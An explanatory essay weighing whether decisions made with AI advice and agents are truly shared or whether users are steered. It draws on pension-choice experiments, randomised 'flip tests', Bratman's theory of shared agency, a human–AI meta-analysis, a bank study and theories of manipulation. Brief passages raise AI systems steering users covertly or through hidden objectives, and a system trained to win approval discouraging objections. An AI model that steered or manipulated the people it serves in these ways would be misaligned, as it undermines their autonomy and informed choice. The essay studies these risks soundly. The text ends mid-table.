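# Whether decisions made with AI support are shared, or people are steered by the system

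## What it means for a person and an AI system to decide together

In decision-making with AI support, a person makes a choice, such as which fund should hold their retirement savings, using an AI system's output as an input. The wide range of examples in *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) includes hospital alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), cars that do most of the driving while a human watches, and first drafts that a language model writes and a person revises.

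In most of these cases the person makes the final decision. Researchers disagree about how much that matters once a system has picked the options, ordered them and supplied the arguments. Some think the person and the system share the decision, while others think the system steers people without their noticing. A third view is that handing a question to a machine can itself be a way of running one's own life, as handing it to a good accountant can be.

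### Five ways into one decision

Take the savings fund. A woman of forty has a workplace pension with three hundred funds on offer, and she has to pick one.

An AI system might rank the funds, so that she reads the top ten and never reaches the rest. Software that selects and ranks items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond, is called a recommender system. Personal agents, programs that carry out tasks through a user's own apps and accounts, do some of this too. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists searching websites for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences as one of the everyday uses. The user then chooses among the apartments the Dot presents.

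The system might also recommend a mix of shares and bonds to her and give reasons for it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of advice. In it, 400 employed South Korean adults with workplace pensions chose a portfolio, read an AI recommendation that was either aggressive or conservative, and could then revise their choice, which most of them did. The choice was hypothetical, but people also consult AI about real purchases. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), many of them use it to compare products and decide what to buy.

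Or the pension provider's software could set a default by preselecting a fund based on her age and salary. Her money goes there unless she changes it. A default is a standard example of a nudge, a change in how options are presented that alters what people choose without removing any options or changing incentives much. Agents do something close to this when they prepare a single plan for the user to approve or reject. In another of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

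The system can also draft her reasons for the choice, whether she has to explain it to her husband or, as a financial adviser, write it up for a client. Security teams already work this way. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI "Companion" in a security operations centre, where analysts sort through alerts about possible computer attacks. The Companion drafted text for the analysts' tickets and attached a recommendation. Analysts who removed the recommendation still kept a median of 94.2% of the draft, compared with 97.2% for those who left it in.

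The system does the most when it acts on her behalf. An agent could, for example, watch the fees and move her money when a cheaper fund appears. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that a chatbot helps word an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. Muse is Meta's personal agent, also from September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes it as able to fill out forms, negotiate for the user and make suggestions unprompted, though it checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything.

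OpenAI has a similar rule for purchases. When a Dot shops, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, adds that the company eventually wants agents to have more control. Users already give a Dot some control by setting out in advance what it may do on its own, as OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains.

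One agent can do all five of these things during a single purchase, which is partly why it has become hard to say who decided.

### The last word, the difference and the reasons

That question runs together three others: who has the last word, whose contribution changes the outcome, and whose reasons the decision rests on.

The last word is a matter of procedure and is the easiest of the three to check. The user has the last word on a purchase by a Dot, for example. But a person can have the last word and not use it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn that under time pressure or a heavy caseload, human supervision can be reduced to quick endorsement, with the machine supplying "the framing, alternatives, and default recommendation". They would ask whether the human has the time, information, incentives and attention to contest what the machine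 proposes.

A joint decision is any decision to which a person and an AI system both contribute, whoever has the last word. This definition is minimal, so someone who thinks the system had far too much influence can still accept it. A contribution changes the outcome if a different contribution would have led to a different outcome, and this can be true of both the person's and the system's. Suppose software cuts three hundred funds down to five, and a saver picks the one with the lowest fees. Showing her another five would have led to a different fund, and so would showing the same five to a saver who cared more about past returns than about fees. Because each contribution may have been enough to change the result, the decision can't sensibly be described as 70% hers and 30% the machine's.

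A person's reasons can vary independently of both of these. If she had settled on a cheap index fund months ago and the system happens to list it first, the system hasn't changed her choice. Yet when her brother asks why she chose it, she may repeat the system's paragraph about diversification. If the system instead suggests a fund she has never heard of, she might read the fee table, check the fund against her plan to retire at sixty and buy it. She wouldn't have bought it without the system, but the reasons are still hers in any ordinary sense.

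The case of the security analysts is less clear. They plainly made some decisions themselves, since they closed as benign 26 of 40 alerts that the Companion labelled uncertain. But most of the text on the tickets came from the Companion. Much of that text may just describe the alert, so heavy reuse is weak evidence that the analysts adopted the Companion's reasoning.

### Autonomy and its two parts

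Philosophers usually treat the question about reasons as a question of autonomy, which means governing one's own choices. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) apply the term to a person's beliefs and values as well as to single actions.

Autonomy has two parts, competence and authenticity. Competence is the skill and understanding needed to judge the matter oneself. The saver has it if she can read a fee table and knows what a 30% fall in the market would do to her plans. Authenticity is acting on reasons and values that one would, on reflection, accept as one's own. A day trader may be highly competent but fall short on authenticity if months of app notifications produced an appetite for risk that the trader would disown on realising where it came from. A person who is quite sure that she wants safety but has never understood bonds has authenticity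 but falls short on competence.

Both parts can vary from one area of life to another. Buijsman and colleagues point out that if a programmer loses some ability to code unaided but writes better code with the assistant than she ever did alone, she may have lost nothing that matters. They think losing control over one's decisions and values is much more serious.

Deference means adopting the system's answer instead of forming one's own judgement. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use the term "AI delegation" for a similar idea. Acting on a model's answer in an important decision, with little checking or comparison, would count as delegation, while asking it for background information need not. They add that most existing studies record what people intend to do or report doing, so nobody yet knows how common delegation is.

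Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to deference, but people can also defer on purpose. A saver who knows that she cannot value a bond may do so after asking around about which systems are good. Theories of autonomy disagree about whether deliberate deference counts as self-rule. Laitinen and Sahlgren include consent to other people's guidance among the things a person can do autonomously, and they also cite Kant, for whom blind obedience to authority was the opposite of autonomy.

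Steering moves a person towards an outcome favoured by the system or its owner, through influence the person has not weighed. The owner's interest is sometimes easy to find. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company plans to fund Muse with a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Meta would then earn more when users buy more, which gives it a motive for steering but does not show that Muse steers anyone.

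A system can also favour an outcome without anyone having planned it. Its lean is the option it favours when more than one is defensible, and that lean may be left over from training. In the South Korean pension study, two leading AI models received identical information but recommended substantively different portfolios, which hints at such unplanned leans.

### Weight of advice

Much of the research on AI advice uses a set-up in which the person acts as judge and the machine as advisor. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe it in a review of 22 experiments. If the judge gives a number before hearing the advice and another one afterwards, researchers can work out the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that the person moved:

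$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose the saver first thinks she should put away 100 dollars a month, the system advises 200, and she settles on 160. She has moved 60 of the 100 dollars between her estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the advice. The weight is above 1 if she overshoots the advice and below 0 if she moves away from it. When the advice equals her first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even though the agreement may have made her much more confident.

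A high weight is not in itself a sign of poor judgement. Suppose that her estimates and the system's both scatter around the true answer without bias, and that their errors are independent. The most accurate blend then gives the advice a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{system}}^2}$$

where σ is the typical size of each one's error. If she is typically off by 20 and the system by 10, the best weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. At 0.6 she is giving the advice too little weight.

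The number has other limits. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half ignored it and half adopted it completely. Some people would also have changed their estimate on reflection without any advice, which researchers can detect only with a comparison group. And because the measure starts from the first estimate, it misses any influence that a ranked list or a default had already had on that estimate.

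### The flip test

The flip test doesn't require a first estimate. Researchers flip a coin to decide whether the system recommends option A or option B to each person, then compare how often each group chooses A. Because the recommendation is random, the system caused any difference beyond sampling noise. The same method works for a default or the order of a list.

Let $p_A$ be the share of people who choose A when the system recommends A, and $p_B$ the share who choose B when it recommends B. When the system recommends B, a share of $1 - p_B$ choose A anyway. The gap between the two groups in the share choosing A is therefore $p_A - (1 - p_B)$, or $p_A + p_B - 1$. If $p$ is the average of $p_A$ and $p_B$, the gap is $2p - 1$. People who ignore a recommendation set by a coin flip will still match it half the time, so $p = 0.5$ gives a gap of zero.

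In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a test of this kind on 50 professional analysts working with an AI coding agent. On four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's randomly assigned lean 86% of the time and against it 14% of the time, a gap of 72 percentage points. If nobody goes against the agent out of contrariness, this means that the agent's lean determines the choice in 72 of every 100 such decisions. In the other 28, the analyst has a firm preference, which matches the agent's lean by chance about 14 times, bringing the total agreement to 86.

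The flip test shows fairly directly whether the system's contribution changes the outcome, but not whose reasons the decision rests on. The agents in this trial made the best honest case for the lean they were assigned, and the test counts an analyst who thought hard about that case and found it convincing the same as one who accepted it without scrutiny. The test also requires both options to be defensible, since otherwise the researchers would be giving bad advice to half of the participants.

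### Reliance without a right answer

Most research on AI advice has instead examined whether people rely on a system when they should. In a common definition cited by Raees and Papangelis, appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. This standard is more demanding than a count of how often people agree with the machine. A person who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will score well on accuracy without exercising any judgement.

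All of these terms, including over-reliance and under-reliance, apply only where a decision can be checked against a correct answer. It is usually possible to find out eventually whether a scan shows a tumour, but many of the decisions that professionals keep for themselves have no correct answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence, questions that often have several reasonable answers. The analysts in the trial were evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) describes one of their choices, which was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Neither measure is the correct one, so an analyst to whom the agent suggests yield per hectare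 cannot over-rely on it by accepting incorrect advice or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. A study that looked only for those two errors would find nothing wrong, even if the agent had settled every choice.

When someone chooses a savings fund, some options are plainly bad, such as a fund that charges double for the same holdings. The choice among the sound ones depends on how much risk the saver is willing to bear. In thirty years she will know which fund paid more, but that will not show which was right for her at forty, when nobody could know the returns. A researcher could instead judge her choice against her own aims, but would need a record of those aims from before the system could have shaped them.

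## The case that the decision is shared

The argument that the decision is shared begins with the saver's aims, which she chose herself. She wants to stop work at sixty, and she would accept a smaller pension to avoid losing a third of it in a bad year. She also knows things that the system can get only from her, such as that her husband's job is shaky and that her mother will soon need care. And she can refuse what the system proposes, such as a fund heavy in oil companies if she objects to oil.

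People who think the decision is shared can concede that the system does nearly all of the searching and most of the writing. An architect draws all the plans for a house, but the clients share in deciding what gets built because they said what they needed and sent back the first two designs.

There is some evidence that people bring their own questions to AI systems. HEC Paris describes a study of more than 1.7 million queries about stocks that users submitted to one of China's largest generative AI platforms. Private investors used the platform to research listed companies, interpret corporate information and think about investment decisions. But we can't tell from a log of questions whether the answers changed what anyone bought, and an investor who asks whether a company has too much debt may have got that worry from an earlier answer.

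A goal can also be so vague that setting it decides very little. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) that human plans are normally partial. His example is a trip to see his sister in Boston, which he can settle on weeks before he works out how to get from the airport to her house. Even before he works that out, the plan rules out a ticket to Paris. By the same reasoning, a saver who leaves the details to a machine still has her plan, and the machine fills it in within limits that she set. How much she has decided depends on what her plan rules out. "No oil, low fees, and no more than a 20% fall in any year" might exclude most of the three hundred funds, while "something sensible" excludes almost none.

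### Bratman's conditions

Two parties can both affect an outcome without acting together. Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to one another to avoid colliding, but they aren't going for a walk together. Bratman takes this example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, and in much of his work he tries to explain what distinguishes acting together from what the strangers do.

In 1992 Bratman described what he called shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman's 2022 version describes the psychology behind these features, using the example of two people who travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both go, and that they go partly because the other intends it too, which rules out forcing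 the other person into the boot of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will adjust to each other along the way. Other things being equal, each will keep to the plan only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open between them. If one needs help with the luggage, the other has a reason to help, because her intention includes her companion's taking part.

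If the companion is an AI system, its responsiveness depends heavily on the set-up. In the South Korean pension experiment, people's opinions of the AI's recommendation could not change it. A long exchange with an agent is closer to what Bratman has in mind. For example, the saver turns down the oil fund, the agent drops energy shares and asks whether she minds mining too, and the question makes her realise that she cares more about fees than about either industry.

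Commitment to the joint activity is harder to find. An agent that pursues a refund for three days, and stops when the user tells it to, behaves as though it were committed. Bratman allows several grounds for this kind of mutual dependence. One is that neither party could succeed without the other, which may well be true of a person and a machine. But the agent persists only as long as its instructions tell it to, and the company that runs it can change them overnight.

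Some mutual support seems easy. The system can point out that the saver has read a monthly fee as a yearly one, and she can upload the statement it is missing. Support is harder when her part is to disagree. A partner committed to supporting her would help her find the best objection to its own proposal, but a system rewarded in training for getting proposals approved might not.

A sceptic will answer that even a system that passes all of these tests only imitates cooperation. Bratman explains his travellers' behaviour by their intentions, and by the fact that it would be irrational of them to intend the trip and knowingly wreck it. If a language model has no intentions, it behaves as if it were cooperating but lacks the intentions that are meant to explain such behaviour. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, accept that even very advanced systems fall short of the usual conditions for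 joint action, but argue that those conditions are far too demanding. They would count some exchanges between people and machines as minimal joint actions, which are more than tool use.

Bratman calls his approach a "strategy of sufficiency." His conditions are enough for acting together, but he does not say they are necessary, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role. His account therefore doesn't rule out sharing a decision with a machine that has no intentions, though no one has shown that this is possible. For the question of who decided, the machine's inner life probably matters less than whether the person's contributions really change what it does, and researchers can check that without a theory of machine minds.

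Bratman also allows participants to have different reasons for taking part. So an agent whose owner takes a cut of each sale could, in principle, still share a decision with the buyer. Sharing becomes much harder if the agent silently skips a cheaper shop that pays no commission, because their plans no longer fit together and the buyer cannot see this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, two people could satisfy Bratman's account of shared intention and still completely fail to make their plans fit. His account of shared activity requires more, because the intentions must lead to the activity through mutual responsiveness. A saver and a system may both be aiming at a cheap fund, but if the system ranks the funds and the saver clicks on one, they are hardly sharing an activity.

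### The extended mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. More generally, they argue that if we would call a process thinking had it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

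They don't extend this to every reference book. Otto always has his notebook with him, finds things in it easily and trusts them automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was needed. An AI assistant on a phone is at least as handy as the notebook. If it stores the saver's retirement age and her dislike of oil, and brings them up when she compares funds, the parallel with Otto is quite good. It is much weaker for a paragraph about diversification that the model has just written, because she has never accepted it before.

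The argument also doesn't show sharing, because if the assistant is part of the saver's mind, she was the only party to the decision. The condition of automatic trust is another problem. Such trust is harmless in Otto's case because he wrote the notebook, but with a system that keeps producing new recommendations, it looks a lot like automation bias. The less the saver checks those recommendations, the better her assistant qualifies as part of her mind, and the harder it is to believe that she is governing her own choice.

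### What sharing could gain

The practical argument for sharing decisions rests on complementarity, which means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone.

Suppose a lender and a machine each predict whether a borrower will default. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They disagree in the other 32%, and one of them must be right in those cases because there are only two options.

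Assume that the person accepts any answer on which they agree. If she always defers when they disagree, she is right in half of those cases, and the total is 64% + 16% = 80%. Tossing a coin gives the same result. But if she can pick the right side in 70% of the disagreements, she gains 22.4 points instead of 16, and joint accuracy rises to 86.4%. More generally,

$$\text{joint accuracy} = 0.8 + d\,(q - 0.5)$$

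where $d$ is the share of cases in which they disagree and $q$ is the share of disagreements that she settles correctly. If $q$ is 0.5, sharing gains nothing however often they disagree. It also gains little if they rarely disagree. A person and a machine that learned from the same textbooks might differ in only 10% of cases, and then the same 70% skill lifts accuracy to just 82%.

Equal accuracy is also a favourable assumption. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the machine 90%. They now disagree in 34% of cases, and the machine is right in about 79% of those. To do better than always deferring to the machine, the person would have to settle more than 79% of disagreements correctly. If she settles 70% correctly, as before, the pair is right 86.8% of the time, which is much better than she would do alone but worse than the machine would.

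Larger groups can be more accurate than their individual members even when no one knows who is right. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time will be right by majority vote 89.6% of the time. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that mixed humans and AI systems were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. This is good evidence that humans and AI systems complement each other, but weaker evidence for the kind of sharing in which a person keeps the last word, since anyone can be outvoted in a majority vote.

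### The record of human–AI combinations

The largest test of complementarity is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a preregistered meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). From 5,126 papers, they kept the 74 that reported how well the human did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. These papers contained 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 370 effect sizes. The effect sizes are measured in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

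| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

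On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The effects varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular system will perform.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but it differs statistically significantly from the loss in decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then usually had the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect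 in those experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be positive or negative.

The difference in results by who was better alone fits how often people must settle disagreements correctly for the pair to match its better member. In one set of experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If the people's and the AI's errors were independent, the people needed to settle about 69% of disagreements correctly to match the AI, and their results imply that they managed about 60%. When the same researchers used the same design with pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

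Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Their starting point may also matter. People who are better than the AI can keep their own answer unless they have a good reason to switch, but those who are worse would need to start from the AI's answer, and many won't do that or don't know they are worse. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanation, made no significant difference on average.

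These results count against the idea that a human's final choice generally adds accuracy. AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, which probably makes the problem worse, because overruling a system is more likely to lower accuracy when the system is more often the better judge. But the researchers in these experiments chose the goal and how to score it, so the meta-analysis measures only how much people help to reach a goal and doesn't cover their part in choosing one. A saver choosing among sound funds, for example, is partly choosing a goal, since the choice depends on how much risk she wants to bear. The meta-analysis also excludes any task that the human or the AI could not do alone.

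### A banker between the AI and the customer

Experiments with real customers can show how they respond to advice that a person and a machine produced together. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, and it was correct for 73% of the loans not used in training.

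Twenty-seven bankers then each assessed ten loans, first alone and again after seeing the AI's risk rating. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation on whether to invest, to make the bankers think about the rating. They also drew some of the bankers' recommendations for payment and paid ten euros for each correct one, which gave the bankers some reason to try. The bankers moved towards the AI but did not simply copy it, and their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases.

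The advice was a joint decision, since both the bankers and the AI had changed it. It was no more accurate than the AI's own advice, which was 3 percentage points more accurate on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the bankers departed from the AI's advice in 30% of cases and this lowered accuracy by 3 points, about 45% of their departures were improvements, slightly fewer than expected by chance. In the terms of the worked example, they contributed to the decision but could not tell whether their judgement or the AI's advice was right.

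Customers nevertheless followed the advice more often when a banker was involved. The researchers recruited 137 people in two branches and analysed the choices of 130. Each customer had 100 euros to invest in each of ten loans, and decided once before and once after receiving advice. Some were told that the advice came from an AI, some that it came from a banker working with an AI, and some received the banker-and-AI advice with no mention of the AI. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it in 79% of cases if a banker had worked with the AI, and in 68% if it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, and it was largest for the riskier loans.

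Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as much as those who heard about both, so they were evidently not reasoning that two advisers are better than one. A later online experiment had a similar result. The 87 people in the analysis all saw the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. They still followed it somewhat more if a banker had been involved, even though they had guessed beforehand that bankers alone were right less than 70% of the time. Among people who were unsure of their own choices, the difference was partly explained by what Yang and colleagues call emotional trust, a feeling of comfort with the adviser.

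Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs for the bank's customers were about 45% higher with the banker involved than with the AI alone. The customers contributed to the decision by weighing the loans and making the final choice. But it is hard to call the decision shared in Bratman's sense, because the bank had fixed the advice in advance and the customers could not answer back. The banker's extra effect came from reassurance, not better advice. This influence helped the customers, but the researchers warn that it would have harmed them if the advice had been bad.

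### A right of refusal that nobody uses

The bank's customers did use their freedom to refuse. On the four loans with identical advice, they went against it in 21% of cases when a banker was involved and in 32% when the AI advised alone. Users of AI agents may refuse much less often. If a user has approved a hundred plans in a row, a critic can fairly ask what the right to refuse contributed, since a script that approved every plan would have left the same record.

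One reply is that a safeguard can matter even when it isn't used. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal may not touch it for a whole lesson, but she still helps keep the car safe if she would have braked for a child in the road. A user may also stop refusing proposals because her earlier refusals worked. Once an agent learns that she turns down every television over $500, it will stop proposing them, and her limit will shape each plan without her having to repeat it.

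This reply is sound only if the person would refuse a bad plan. Suppose two users have each approved a hundred plans, but one reads each plan and the other clicks without looking. If the next plan includes a $900 television that neither wants, the first user would refuse it and the second would approve it. A company could find out which kind of user it has by inserting a few bad plans, with payment switched off, and counting the refusals. The warning from Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno about time, information and attention applies here, since the same person may check plans carefully on Monday morning and approve them without reading by Friday.

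A person who reliably refuses options she finds unacceptable still has only limited influence over the decision. She can rule out some funds, but if five are acceptable to her, she may well buy whichever one the system puts first. The professional analysts in the randomised trial were in that position because every option the agent could favour was defensible. Such a choice is shared only if the person contributes something that could change which acceptable option is chosen, such as a preference she has already formed or a question that makes the system reassess the options.

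## The case that people are steered

People who think AI systems steer their users believe that the order of a list regularly settles choices like the saver's. They also think the system influences her much earlier, by affecting what she notices, worries about and comes to want.

### Hypernudges

Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares two ways of influencing a driver. A speed hump slows him down, though he can take it at full speed if he accepts the jolt. Google Maps suggests a route. Both are nudges because he can ignore them. But the hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, while Google Maps responds to an ignored turn by working out a new suggestion from the driver's position and the live traffic.

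A hypernudge is a nudge that software keeps adjusting to the individual, using data about that person and others. Yeung describes the data as flowing in three directions. A pension provider's app that worked this way would change what it showed a saver in response to what she did. It would also send a record of her behaviour to the provider, which could reuse it, perhaps to sell her insurance. Finally, it would adjust her screen based on what millions of other customers had done.

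Google Maps is a mild example of steering, because the driver chose the destination and will soon know whether he got there quickly. A saver choosing a fund has to wait twenty years to learn how her choice turned out, and the provider may care more than she does about which fund she ends up in. Yeung is concerned with nudges like the saver's, which push people toward what the designer prefers.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

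Yeung's account explains how the influence works, and many philosophers use the concept of manipulation to explain what is wrong with it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

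Manipulation differs from persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can assess, and from coercion, which removes every reasonable alternative. People can usually tell when they are being persuaded or coerced. Only some nudges count as manipulation. A nutrition label works in the open and helps people think, but putting the salad at eye level is "plausibly manipulative", even if it benefits the diners.

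Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, reconstruct the argument against online technologies as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Online technologies influence the people who use them.
2. This influence is manipulative.
3. Manipulative influence undermines autonomy.
4. So online technologies undermine autonomy.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Susser and colleagues support the second by pointing out that companies collect enough data to find a person's weak spots, that apps can act on them at the right moment, and that people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it. For example, Uber's app has reminded drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal. But Susser and colleagues accept that many people see through such tactics, so the premise holds for only some online technologies.

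The third premise rests on both parts of autonomy. Hidden influence can undermine a person's competence by interfering with her ability to deliberate, and her authenticity by leading her to act for reasons she never endorsed. Susser and colleagues think this is a harm even when the manipulator is kind and the result is good, though a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

Klenk and Hancock reject the third premise. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which reminds its users of their goals and helps them question habits they picked up from other people. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends to train for a triathlon and fully endorses the decision. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her but that she is still autonomous. This is a strange example of manipulation, since the app works by getting her to examine her reasons. Their general point is stronger. Someone else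 may have shaped the standards a person uses to endorse a motive, however carefully she applies them. They conclude that showing a technology to be manipulative doesn't settle whether it reduces autonomy, which has to be tested.

### Manipulation as indifference

Klenk also rejects the definition itself. *(Online) manipulation* (2021) argues that manipulation is careless influence. One party manipulates another if it aims to get her to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether its method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) renames this the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators take great care.

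The two accounts disagree about one of Klenk's examples. Zaire is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She has no plans to have children, knows exactly why the adverts are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Nothing about the influence is hidden from her, so on the first account she hasn't been manipulated. On Klenk's account the marketing is manipulative, because the advertisers chose it to sell products, regardless of whether it showed her any reason to want a child.

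Susser and colleagues could reply that Zaire understands the targeting but not which of her feelings it plays on. That may be true of Zaire, but the reply is less convincing for another of Klenk's cases, in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The daughter clearly sees what he is doing, and she still cancels the trip.

The accounts can also disagree in the other direction. A pension app might learn that a saver reads most carefully when she is worried about money, and secretly wait for an evening when she is worried to show her an honest comparison of fees. Susser and colleagues would count this as manipulation because the timing is hidden and exploits a weakness. But it doesn't meet Klenk's condition if the provider chose that evening because she would understand the fees best then.

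This disagreement has practical consequences. If concealment is what makes influence manipulative, telling people about it should do much to solve the problem. If indifference does, the adverts are just as manipulative after Zaire understands them. Klenk worries that the first definition makes it too easy for governments to educate the public and leave the companies alone. But the indifference view may cover too much, and Klenk admits that it could class generative AI systems as manipulative very broadly.

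### Routes of influence

A system can influence a decision by several routes, and they differ in how easily a person could notice and correct for them.

Selecting the options is probably the hardest form of steering to notice. If software shows a saver ten funds out of three hundred, she can't see from her screen what the other 290 were like. Irene Unceta, quoted in Esade's *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy*, compares AI to a classroom, where whether a student speaks up depends on the teacher and the other students as well as on what the student thinks. She argues that AI similarly affects "which options seem available, relevant, or meaningful".

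The order of the options matters because people stop reading before the end of the list. Yeung gives the example of search engine users, who can look through hundreds of thousands of results but rarely go past the first page or two. The search company also sells the most prominent positions. A saver can correct for this by sorting the list herself, if the app lets her and she thinks to do it.

People can in principle see a default, but they tend to accept it because that takes less work than choosing an alternative. The effect is greater when the same system has prepared everything else. Bader's *The autonomy paradox* describes a human who approves a decision after the AI has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. Rejecting the default would then mean redoing most of the work.

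Framing changes how a person sees an option without changing the option. A fund that charges 1% a year sounds cheap. If she invests a lump sum for 25 years and the charge cuts its annual growth from 5% to 4%, she ends up with about 21% less money. "One per cent" and "a fifth of your savings" both describe the charge accurately, and the system has to describe it somehow. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulator can set a reference point for judging costs, or mention what other people chose.

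Supplying ready arguments looks like persuasion, which is usually acceptable. The saver can check each argument for a fund, but she can't easily check why she got these arguments and not equally good ones for another fund. In the trial with professional analysts, an honest case for an option picked at random was enough to determine most of their choices. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments happen to win votes. On the indifference view, the politician is manipulating them even though everything she says is true. That seems harsh if the voters end up with good reasons, but they have reason to be wary, because she would have used bad arguments if those had worked better. Researchers have since given AI advisers hidden objectives to see whether people notice.

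### The authority of a prediction

The last route requires no advice. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), Naito and Shirado adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, to test whether people change what they do merely because they think an AI has predicted it.

Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held 1 dollar, and Box B held either 3 dollars or nothing. Naito and Shirado told them that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held 3 dollars if the AI had predicted they would take only that box, and was empty if it had predicted they would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction, and their choice couldn't change what was in the boxes, so taking both always paid a dollar more. In the comparison groups, a random device such as a spinning wheel had determined what was in Box B.

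| Study | Took only Box B, comparison group | Took only Box B, AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
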